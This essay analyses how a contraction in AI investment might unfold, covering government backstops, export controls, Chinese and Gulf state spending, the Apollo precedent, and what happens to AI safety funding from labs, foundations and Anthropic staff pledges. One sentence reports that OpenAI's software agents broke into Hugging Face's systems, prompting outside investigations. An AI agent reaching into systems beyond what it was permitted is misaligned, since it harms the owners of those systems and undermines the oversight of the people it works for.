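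The prospect of a government backstop can affect spending even if no official has promised one. Suppose a lender sees a 10% chance each year that a lab will default and expects to lose half the loan if it does. The lender needs about 5 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. If the lender thinks there is an even chance that the government would repay the loan, 2.5 points are enough. The lab can then borrow at a lower rate than its own default risk justifies. Denials like Sacks's should weaken this effect if lenders believe them.

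Officials have continued to deny that a rescue is coming. In September 2026 Bessent said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies, and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was talking about accidents caused by AI, not unpaid debts, but a Treasury secretary whose greatest fear was America falling behind would hardly remind its labs that they were free to slow down. Trump sounded more worried, writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In October, while technology shares were falling, Bessent also dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Governments usually justify a rescue by citing a danger to the whole financial system, so in dismissing that danger he was also refusing a rescue in advance.

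The reported terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 include no federal money. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies will pay for the new teams and audits.

Critics think that support is arriving in less visible forms. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use a distinction by the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. They put three measures from 2026 in the covert group:

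- In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exempted some data-centre debt from rules on packaging loans for sale to investors.
- On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. By late November the bill was before the House.

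The SEC's exemption is the most relevant to funding, because it makes AI debt easier to sell and could let borrowing continue when lenders might otherwise have become cautious. The limit on liability is hard to reconcile with what Bessent said in September. The energy provisions, however, would help companies build faster, which a company whose sales have collapsed does not need to do. Calling all three a bailout confuses helping an industry grow with covering its losses.

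### How security concerns reduce sales

Governments that fear a rival may also stop their own companies from selling to it. In April 2025 the US began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. The company wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the quarter ending in July. Its sales that quarter were $46.7 billion, so the restriction probably reduced them by around 15%.

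China has its own security reasons for refusing American chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. The next month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. But the deal will bring in little money if the Chinese government discourages buyers.

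Export controls cost the industry least during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to other buyers. In a glut there would be no other buyers, so losing the Chinese market would matter much more. The US could then support its chip industry at no cost to the budget by relaxing the controls. That would raise revenue but strengthen China, so fear of falling behind would be a reason to keep the controls in place.

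In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk after it refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. The Pentagon usually reserves that label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic said the label could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, so the larger danger was that defence contractors, and other companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the government, would stop buying from it.

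So far, the dispute has not visibly slowed Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. It may still have lost sales, but growth that fast would hide the loss. Losing $5 billion a year would be painful, but that is only about 6% of annual revenue at October's pace and much less than Anthropic gained in a single quarter. The dispute matters more as evidence about government support. The US was willing to damage one of its strongest AI labs during a race with China because the military wanted control over how it could use the models.

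### China and the Gulf states

China's government has committed large sums, but less than American companies are spending. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it added a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Together the two funds, which will invest the money over several years, equal about a quarter of what the four US hyperscalers spent in the third quarter of 2026. These totals exclude spending on data centres by local governments, state banks and state-owned telecom companies. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

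Chinese local governments built data centres before they had customers for them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the new centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity. Officials cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023, and the central government planned a network for selling the spare computing capacity. State spending therefore did respond to weak demand, but only after the capacity was standing idle. Officials cut unused projects but kept funding domestic chipmaking so that China could do without American suppliers.

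Some of that capacity was idle because the data centres were badly located or had unsuitable chips, rather than because demand for AI was lacking. China's large technology companies were also investing heavily. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Alibaba has its own customers and shareholders, so its budget is better evidence of commercial demand than a provincial data centre is.

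The Gulf states mainly invest in other countries' AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first funders of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia and others agreed to buy the data-centre company Aligned for $40 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which is building data centres in the kingdom.

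These investors have a financial motive, since they buy shares alongside private investors, usually on similar terms, and lose money if the companies fail. Their governments also want an industry to replace oil, and good relations with the US, which decides how many advanced chips they can import. In November 2025 the US allowed Humain and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A fund that invests partly to gain access to chips may keep investing after an ordinary investor would have stopped.

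No fall in demand has yet tested this patience, but Saudi Arabia's record with other strategic projects suggests that it has limits. The Public Investment Fund wrote down its giant construction projects, including the new city of Neom, by about $8 billion at the end of 2024, as costs rose and oil income weakened. The fund then had assets of about $913 billion. Replacing a $220 billion cut for one year would take almost a quarter of that, and many of its assets are hard to sell quickly. Gulf money could keep one or two AI labs going for years, but it could not fund the whole industry.

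### Apollo

The Apollo programme is a clear case of a government paying for an expensive technology that had no customers. President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space." He wanted to reach the moon before the Soviet Union did.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
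|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
| 1974 | $3.3 billion | 1.2% |

NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7% of American GDP, a share equal to $220 billion today. A government that feared China as much as Kennedy feared the Soviet Union could therefore replace all of a 30% cut in private spending. It could not easily replace everything the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, which is about 2.3% of GDP. That is three times NASA's peak share, and Apollo was only part of NASA's budget.

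NASA's spending then fell by 28% in three years. Fiscal 1969 ended three weeks before the first landing, so the cuts came while the race was still officially undecided. Spending fell partly because NASA had finished building its launch sites and designing its rockets. But Congress was also paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and the Soviet lead had disappeared. In August 1968 NASA decided to build no more than the fifteen Saturn V moon rockets it had already ordered. In 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings, although it had already built rockets for them.

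Apollo had a definite goal, and the government could stop after reaching it. AI has no agreed endpoint, so politicians could keep fearing a rival for much longer, or could decide at any point that their country was far enough ahead. AI also has paying customers, so a state would need to cover only part of the cost. Less reassuringly for investors, Apollo suggests that a security budget can shrink as soon as the rival looks less dangerous, even when the engineers are succeeding.

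### What a state would protect

People who expect governments to keep AI going often combine three claims: that a state would protect the technology, that it would protect the data centres, and that it would protect particular companies and their shareholders. The evidence for each claim differs greatly.

There is a good case that the US and China would protect the technology. Both governments describe AI as important to their security, and Trump regards it as a contest with one winner. In the late 1980s DARPA could move Strategic Computing's money from AI to faster computers and still be competing with Japan. That would be harder now, because politicians fear falling behind in AI itself. Protecting the technology is also cheap, since a government could employ several thousand researchers and run a few large data centres for the military for tens of billions of dollars a year.

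But such a programme would preserve only part of frontier AI. A military needs models for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, but may not need a new generation every few months. States have also abandoned technologies that worked, as the US did with the Saturn V. Even if a government fully protected AI research, private construction could still fall by half.

A state has less reason to protect the data centres, since most would keep running without help. In the $100 billion example, running costs are only $10 billion of the $32 billion needed in the first year. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer who gets the site cheaply can keep it running on less than a third of the revenue the original investors needed. Bankrupt American telecom companies kept their networks running in much the same way.

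The argument for public support is stronger for new data centres. Because chips last only a few years, a country that stopped building would soon have much less useful capacity than a rival that continued. A government worried about that might guarantee loans or extend the tax credit. But it would have little reason to support all the planned capacity if customers were not using what already existed. Chinese officials, who care about the same race, cancelled projects when existing capacity was going unused.

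Protection for particular companies is the most doubtful of the three, though some evidence supports it. The government became a shareholder in Intel while the company was in trouble. It might also want to save a frontier AI lab, because only a few labs can build frontier models, their failure would hurt suppliers and lenders across the economy, and a foreign buyer might acquire their models or staff. If the US took stakes in the labs, officials would also have a financial reason to save them. In June 2026 Trump said a public partnership in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for it existed.

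However, the government has said that other labs would replace one that failed, which is plausible because several strong American labs are competing. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic could hire its researchers and take over its customers. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that being a leading American lab does not guarantee official protection. A rescue would also be unpopular. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats to refuse one, and in November the Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asked them to rule it out under any circumstances. Both appeals come from the same campaign, so they are weak evidence of wider opinion. But Democrats will have a majority in Congress from January 2027, and a large rescue would probably need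 congressional approval.

Shareholders have even less reason to expect government help than companies do. In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors to keep its factories open. The carmaker still went through bankruptcy, its old shareholders lost almost everything, and the government became the main owner of the new company. A rescue could likewise keep an AI lab operating while the investors who funded its growth got nothing back.

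## What a funding contraction would mean for safety work

Safety work means research, testing and oversight, inside and outside the labs, meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies and their shareholders pay for much of it. A funding contraction would therefore shrink safety budgets, but it would also slow the development that safety researchers are trying to keep up with. Whether it made AI safer would depend largely on whether safety work or development was cut back more.

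### The collapse of FTX

The closest precedent is the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that had opened that February. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). Longterm Wiki, a machine-assisted reference site, counts 262 grants worth $132 million in the first four months, of which about $32 million went to AI safety.

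The fund's whole staff resigned, saying they believed it could not honour the grants it had promised. Grantees awaiting instalments were the most exposed. The news organisation ProPublica, which had a grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, was expecting payments in April 2023 and April 2024 and learned that both were on hold. Longterm Wiki estimates that about $160 million in grants never arrived. That is probably too high, because it equals everything the fund had awarded by September, and grantees had already received some of it.

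Grantees also could not count on keeping the money they had already received. In an American bankruptcy, the administrators can sue to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which studied how to keep AI systems under control, decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX the year before. A small research group with FTX money could not safely spend it until it knew whether the administrators would want it back.

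The obvious replacement was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. At first it became more cautious, pausing most new grants for AI risk, pandemic preparedness and related work for about a month and saying it would raise its standards. FTX's former grantees would be competing for its money, and its capital had shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. It still honoured existing commitments and made urgent grants.

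It then invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money or wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The part of this effort that helped individuals change careers came to only $753,162. The shortage lasted much longer than the pause. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety, was still telling donors that it was unusually short of money.

FTX's failure had nothing to do with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and AI companies became much more valuable while safety groups were looking for new funders. In an AI crash, potential new funders would be losing money too, so safety groups would probably take longer to replace the funding they lost.

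FTX had also bought shares in Anthropic for about $500 million. Its administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. If later share issues had diluted the holding to 2% of the company, it would have been worth about $30 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Future Fund's grantees received none of the gain. A funder in trouble may have to sell its best asset early, and others may have a prior claim on the proceeds.

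### Who pays for safety work now

The amounts in the table are not comparable, since some are a year's spending, others are pledges, and several include money for causes other than AI safety.

| Source | Recent figure | Dependence on AI company values |
|---|---|---|
| Teams and computing inside the labs | No separate budgets published | High |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $140 million for technical safety research in 2025 | Substantial |
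| Anthropic's founders and staff | $112 billion pledged by founders; about $2 billion of matching charges in one quarter | Almost complete |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion approved in the first eight months of 2026 | Almost complete |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Low |

The labs are probably the largest source of funding for safety research. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If 1% of that went to safety research, the $188 million would exceed what Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety research in all of 2025. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (how models work internally) in-house because the work also has commercial value. That gives the company a reason to protect that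 research in a downturn, at least where customers benefit.

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work outside the labs. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that it directed more than half of all charitable money for AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has given more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025. Coefficient Giving also holds AI investments and has promised part of the future proceeds to a malaria charity, according to *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026).

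Some of this money pays for outside scrutiny of the labs. After OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value frontier AI. This applies more to the money safety groups hope to receive than to the grants they already have, which come largely from a Facebook fortune. But because Meta spends so heavily on AI, even that fortune could shrink in an AI crash.

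Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in donation matching, and that a programme for early employees gave three shares for each one they donated. The company matches gifts in shares, so the $2 billion of charges in its third-quarter accounts cost it no cash. The staff choose the charities, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

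Matched gifts of shares lose value if the price falls before the recipient sells them. Suppose an early employee donates $1 million of shares and Anthropic adds another $3 million of shares. If the price falls 60% before the charity sells, the charity receives $1.6 million instead of $4 million. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a crash before then would greatly reduce what they could give.

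Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and, if the board agrees, to add 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set level. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, the 5% would be worth $75 billion. If that value fell by 60%, the shares would be worth $30 billion, and the company would have no reason under this formula to add more. Safety research stays inside the company, so it is not the fund's main purpose. Anthropic lists helping workers who lose out to AI as one possible use.

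The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, it would be worth $325 billion, and a 60% fall in that valuation would bring it back to $130 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving is small by comparison but growing very fast. It granted about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, then approved $1 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written summary of public information. Almost all the 2025 money went to 208 American community nonprofits. The foundation now lists "AI Resilience", which covers practical technical solutions for reducing AI's risks, as one of its three initial programmes. Another is medical research, so safety groups will get only part of any increase.

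Public bodies depend least on AI shares, because taxes pay for them. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds outside research. Its annual budget of £66 million is roughly what the four hyperscalers spend on capital projects in an hour. The institute could preserve some expertise through a crash, but not replace the labs' safety teams.

### How a fall in shares reaches grantees

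A hypothetical funder has $10 billion, 80% of it in AI shares. The shares fall 60%, about the median fall in Gildea's sample of past busts. The funder gives away 10% of its wealth each year and has already promised $300 million of next year's grants.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $8.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Other assets | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total wealth | $10.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
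| Yearly grants | $1.0 billion | $520 million |
| Already promised | $300 million | $300 million |
| Left for new grants | $700 million | $220 million |

The funder loses 48% of its wealth, but its new grants fall by 69% because it meets its existing commitments first. Open Philanthropy did the same in November 2022, so new applicants bore most of the cuts. If the funder's other assets also fell by 20%, which is likely if an AI crash brought down the whole stock market, it would lose 52% of its wealth.

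In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. In that case, the same funder would lose 64% of its wealth even if its other assets kept their value. One commenter on Chen's questions reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10%, and thought it might be higher. This is only a guess, but a 10% chance of losing most of a field's funding justifies some preparation.

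Percentage losses can make the danger look worse than it is, because much of the wealth is new. After a 60% fall, the pledges of Anthropic's founders would still be worth about $45 billion. Giving 1% of that to AI safety each year would provide $450 million, more than three times Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025. A crash could therefore leave the field with more money than it had in 2025 and still ruin groups that had hired in expectation of a boom. Pollard cites a projection that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to charitable giving, but an organisation that plans around its share of that money is relying on current valuations holding up.

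### How a contraction could help

The main argument that a contraction would help safety work is that it would give researchers more time. Suppose researchers need nine months to develop a test for a dangerous ability, and a lab releases a new generation of models every six months. By the time the test is ready, the lab has released a newer model, which may behave differently. If a shortage of money lengthens the gap between generations to a year, the test is ready three months before the next model. Regulators and outside testers would gain time in the same way.

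A contraction would also lower the cost of safety work. Data centres without enough customers would rent out chips more cheaply, and labs that were hiring less would no longer outbid nonprofits for researchers. Suppose a safety group spends $5 million a year on computing and $5 million on staff, and its income falls by 48% to $5.2 million. If computing becomes 60% cheaper and salaries fall by 20%, its old programme would cost $6 million, and the group could afford 87% of it. If computing becomes only 20% cheaper and salaries do not fall, the programme would cost $9 million, and the group could afford 58% of it.

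Labs with idle chips could also give computing away at little cost to themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, to study the safety of models that anyone can download. Such credits would cost a lab less in a glut than in a shortage, because they would be less likely to use capacity that a customer would have paid for.

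Cheap computing would also help the labs' capability research, which weakens the argument about time. Labs also have to pay for much of the capacity they have ordered, so they might keep training large models for a year or two after investors lost interest. The slowdown would be most useful if it came before donors cut their grants, but the grants are likely to fall first, since a foundation can stop making new ones within days.

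Some donors think a fall in AI shares would matter less than it appears from the figures, because safety money is worth less when AI progress is slow. This reasoning, which appears in one of the comments in Chen, is also behind "mission hedging", in which a donor who worries about AI deliberately owns AI shares. The donor becomes richer if AI advances quickly, when safety work becomes urgent, and loses money if AI stalls, when the money is needed less.

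This works only if the shares fall because AI has stalled. After the telecom crash, internet traffic kept growing even as carriers went bankrupt. AI labs could likewise cut their prices until shareholders lost most of their money, while the models kept getting better and more people used them. The donors would then have much less to give while safety work was as urgent as ever.

### How a contraction could do harm

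A lab with plenty of cash can wait for safety tests. If it has enough money for three years, a three-month delay uses up a twelfth of it. If it has enough for only six months, the same delay uses up half, and its managers may decide that the lab must release the model now to survive.

The danger is greatest when a lab is close to failing. Suppose a rushed release has a 30% chance of saving the company and a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. The owners are already about to lose everything, so an accident would cost them little more, and most of the harm would fall on other people. A healthy lab has much more to lose from the same accident, because customers would leave and its shares would fall.

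Enforcing safety rules also costs money. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken terms unrelated to safety, but a lab that needed every sale would be slower to turn any of them away.

Investors may already influence how labs talk about safety. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would not slow development unless the whole industry did. Anthropic wrote this while it had more than $130 billion in cash. A lab with little money left would have even more reason to reassure investors. However,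 a prospectus is weak evidence of what managers would do in private.

A funding contraction could weaken outside testing. Nonprofit testers would lose donations, and a lab that had cut its staff might have nobody to give them access and answer their questions. In December 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire auditors, who will rely on fees instead of donations. Fees do not fall with share prices, but a company that pays its own auditor can choose one that is cheap or lenient.

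The effect of fewer labs surviving is harder to predict. Two labs can agree to slow down more easily than five, because each has fewer rivals to watch. But the survivors may race harder if they expect one more success to give them the whole market. The richest companies, such as Google, would be the most likely to survive, and they would be under less pressure to rush than a start-up running out of cash. The most dangerous time may therefore be while several labs are failing, rather than after they have gone.

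### Whether companies cut safety staff first

Past reorganisations only partly support the common expectation that safety teams will be cut first because they bring in little revenue.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then for such work. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing. OpenAI later said it had promised the computing to safety work in general, not to that team. The company was growing quickly at the time, so lack of money cannot explain the decision. The case suggests that a lab's safety budget is insecure even in a boom, and that outsiders cannot easily check whether a lab has kept a promise to set aside a share of its computing.

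Microsoft's 2023 layoffs are closer to a test of what happens when a company cuts costs. In March, while cutting 10,000 jobs, Microsoft laid off what remained of its AI ethics and society team. The team once had about 30 people, but a reorganisation the previous autumn had left it with around seven. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. It was also investing billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it could have afforded to keep the team.

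Twitter, though not an AI lab, is one of the few companies whose safety cuts and total cuts are both known. When Elon Musk cut about half of its staff in November 2022, the head of trust and safety said his department had lost about 15%. By May 2023, trust and safety staff had fallen by about 30%, according to figures the company gave Australia's online safety regulator, while Musk put the fall in total staff at about 80%. However, the number of trust and safety engineers also fell by about 80%, and Musk eliminated almost all of a small team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms.

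These cases do not show that companies generally cut safety staff sooner than others. News reports also exaggerate the pattern, because they cover the closing of safety teams but rarely their survival. A more cautious reading is that companies keep the safety staff that customers, advertisers or the law require, and cut small research teams whose work has no immediate use. At an AI lab, that would mean keeping the people who stop a chatbot from embarrassing a business customer, and cutting those who study dangers that future models might pose. These researchers would be the hardest for outside funders to replace, because their work requires access to the lab's newest models.

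### Three kinds of contraction

Whether a contraction would do safety work more harm than good depends on how deep it is and who pays for the work afterwards. The losses in the table are for the funder with 80% of its wealth in AI shares.

| | Mild slowdown | Sharp crash | Shift to state funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | AI shares fall 20% and spending stops growing | AI shares fall 60% and at least one large lab fails | A government pays for most frontier development |
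| Funder's loss | 16% | 48% | Depends on how the government treats shareholders |
| Frontier training | Grows more slowly | Falls at weak labs, continues at rich ones | Continues where officials see a use for it |
| Main threat to safety work | Smaller grants than groups had planned for | Lab teams, donors and outside testers shrink together | Secrecy, and officials who dislike limits on use |

A mild slowdown would probably help safety work, because researchers would gain time without losing much money. Donors could make up a 16% loss by spending slightly faster, and labs with enough cash would have little reason to break up their safety teams or rush their releases.

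A sharp crash would probably harm safety work at first, because grants would stop while models in training or in use still needed testing. It might help later if development slowed for several years and enough experienced researchers were still in the field. But some might leave before development slowed, because a researcher who loses a grant may need a new job within months, while a contract for computing can run for years.

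State funding would make safety work less dependent on share prices, but officials would decide what counted as safe. Outside testers of a military model could face the same secrecy that forced Carnegie Mellon's researchers to develop the navy's software with false data. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government may remove limits on use, rather than add them, once it becomes the main customer. A state can also pay for independent testing, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute, but the institute has an easier task because it mostly examines models that others have built and paid for.

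### Protecting safety budgets

Reserves are the simplest protection. A safety group that spends $10 million a year and loses 48% of its income needs another $4.8 million a year to carry on as before. A reserve equal to one year's spending would cover the gap for just over two years, longer than the worst of the shortage after FTX collapsed seems to have lasted. The objection is that the money sits idle until then. If the field spent $500 million a year and every group kept such a reserve, that would be $500 million unspent, and people who expect AI to transform the world within three years would rather spend it now.

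Funders can also sell some of their AI shares. If the funder in the example had only 40% of its wealth in them, it would lose 24% of its wealth in a 60% fall instead of 48%. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell before the spring, and large owners could push the price down by selling quickly. Funders who sell would also give up later gains and weaken the mission hedge. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares for more than twice what FTX had paid and still missed most of the rise. A funder could spread the risk of choosing a bad time by selling a fixed part of its shares each year.

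An endowment, a fund whose investment income pays for an organisation permanently, would give safety groups more independence, but it would need to be large. EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* suggests an endowment of $20–50 million for an organisation that evaluates AI models, with costs of $10–20 million a year for decades. Covering those costs with a 4% annual payout would require $250–500 million, so $20–50 million is closer to a few years' reserve. An endowment also commits money to one organisation even if others later do better work, and a crash will shrink it unless its managers avoid AI shares.

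Multi-year grants let groups hire without worrying about the next renewal. In November 2026 Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, promised $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 to health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Safety funders could make similar promises. But a multi-year grant doesn't help once the funder can no longer pay, as happened with ProPublica's. A promise of future shares is even less secure, because the grantee bears the risk that their price will fall. Multi-year grants also leave less for new applicants in a bad year, as the table of the funder's grants shows.

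The remaining proposal is to spend more before a crash. Reid gives two reasons why Good Ventures is speeding up its health grants: it expects much more money to arrive later, when the best opportunities will cost more, and charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums. The chance of a crash is another reason to spend early on AI safety, because a fall in share prices cannot wipe out money that a donor has already spent on training researchers and building working tests. Coefficient Giving is already using *Project Tailwind* to look for people to start new organisations.

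Spending quickly is difficult, though. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving had only three people assessing technical safety grants, and they were handling more than $140 million a year. If assessors have to work much faster, they will approve more weak projects. Rapid growth can also make the next shortage worse. The Future Fund, for example, encouraged people to start careers and organisations that its successors could not all support.

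Funders could avoid part of this problem by giving existing grantees several years of funding in advance, in cash. Grantees could then grow at their own pace and keep the unspent money as a reserve, which a later fall in the funder's wealth would not affect. But the funder could no longer stop paying if the work disappointed, so this approach suits organisations with a long record better than the new ones Coefficient Giving hopes to create.
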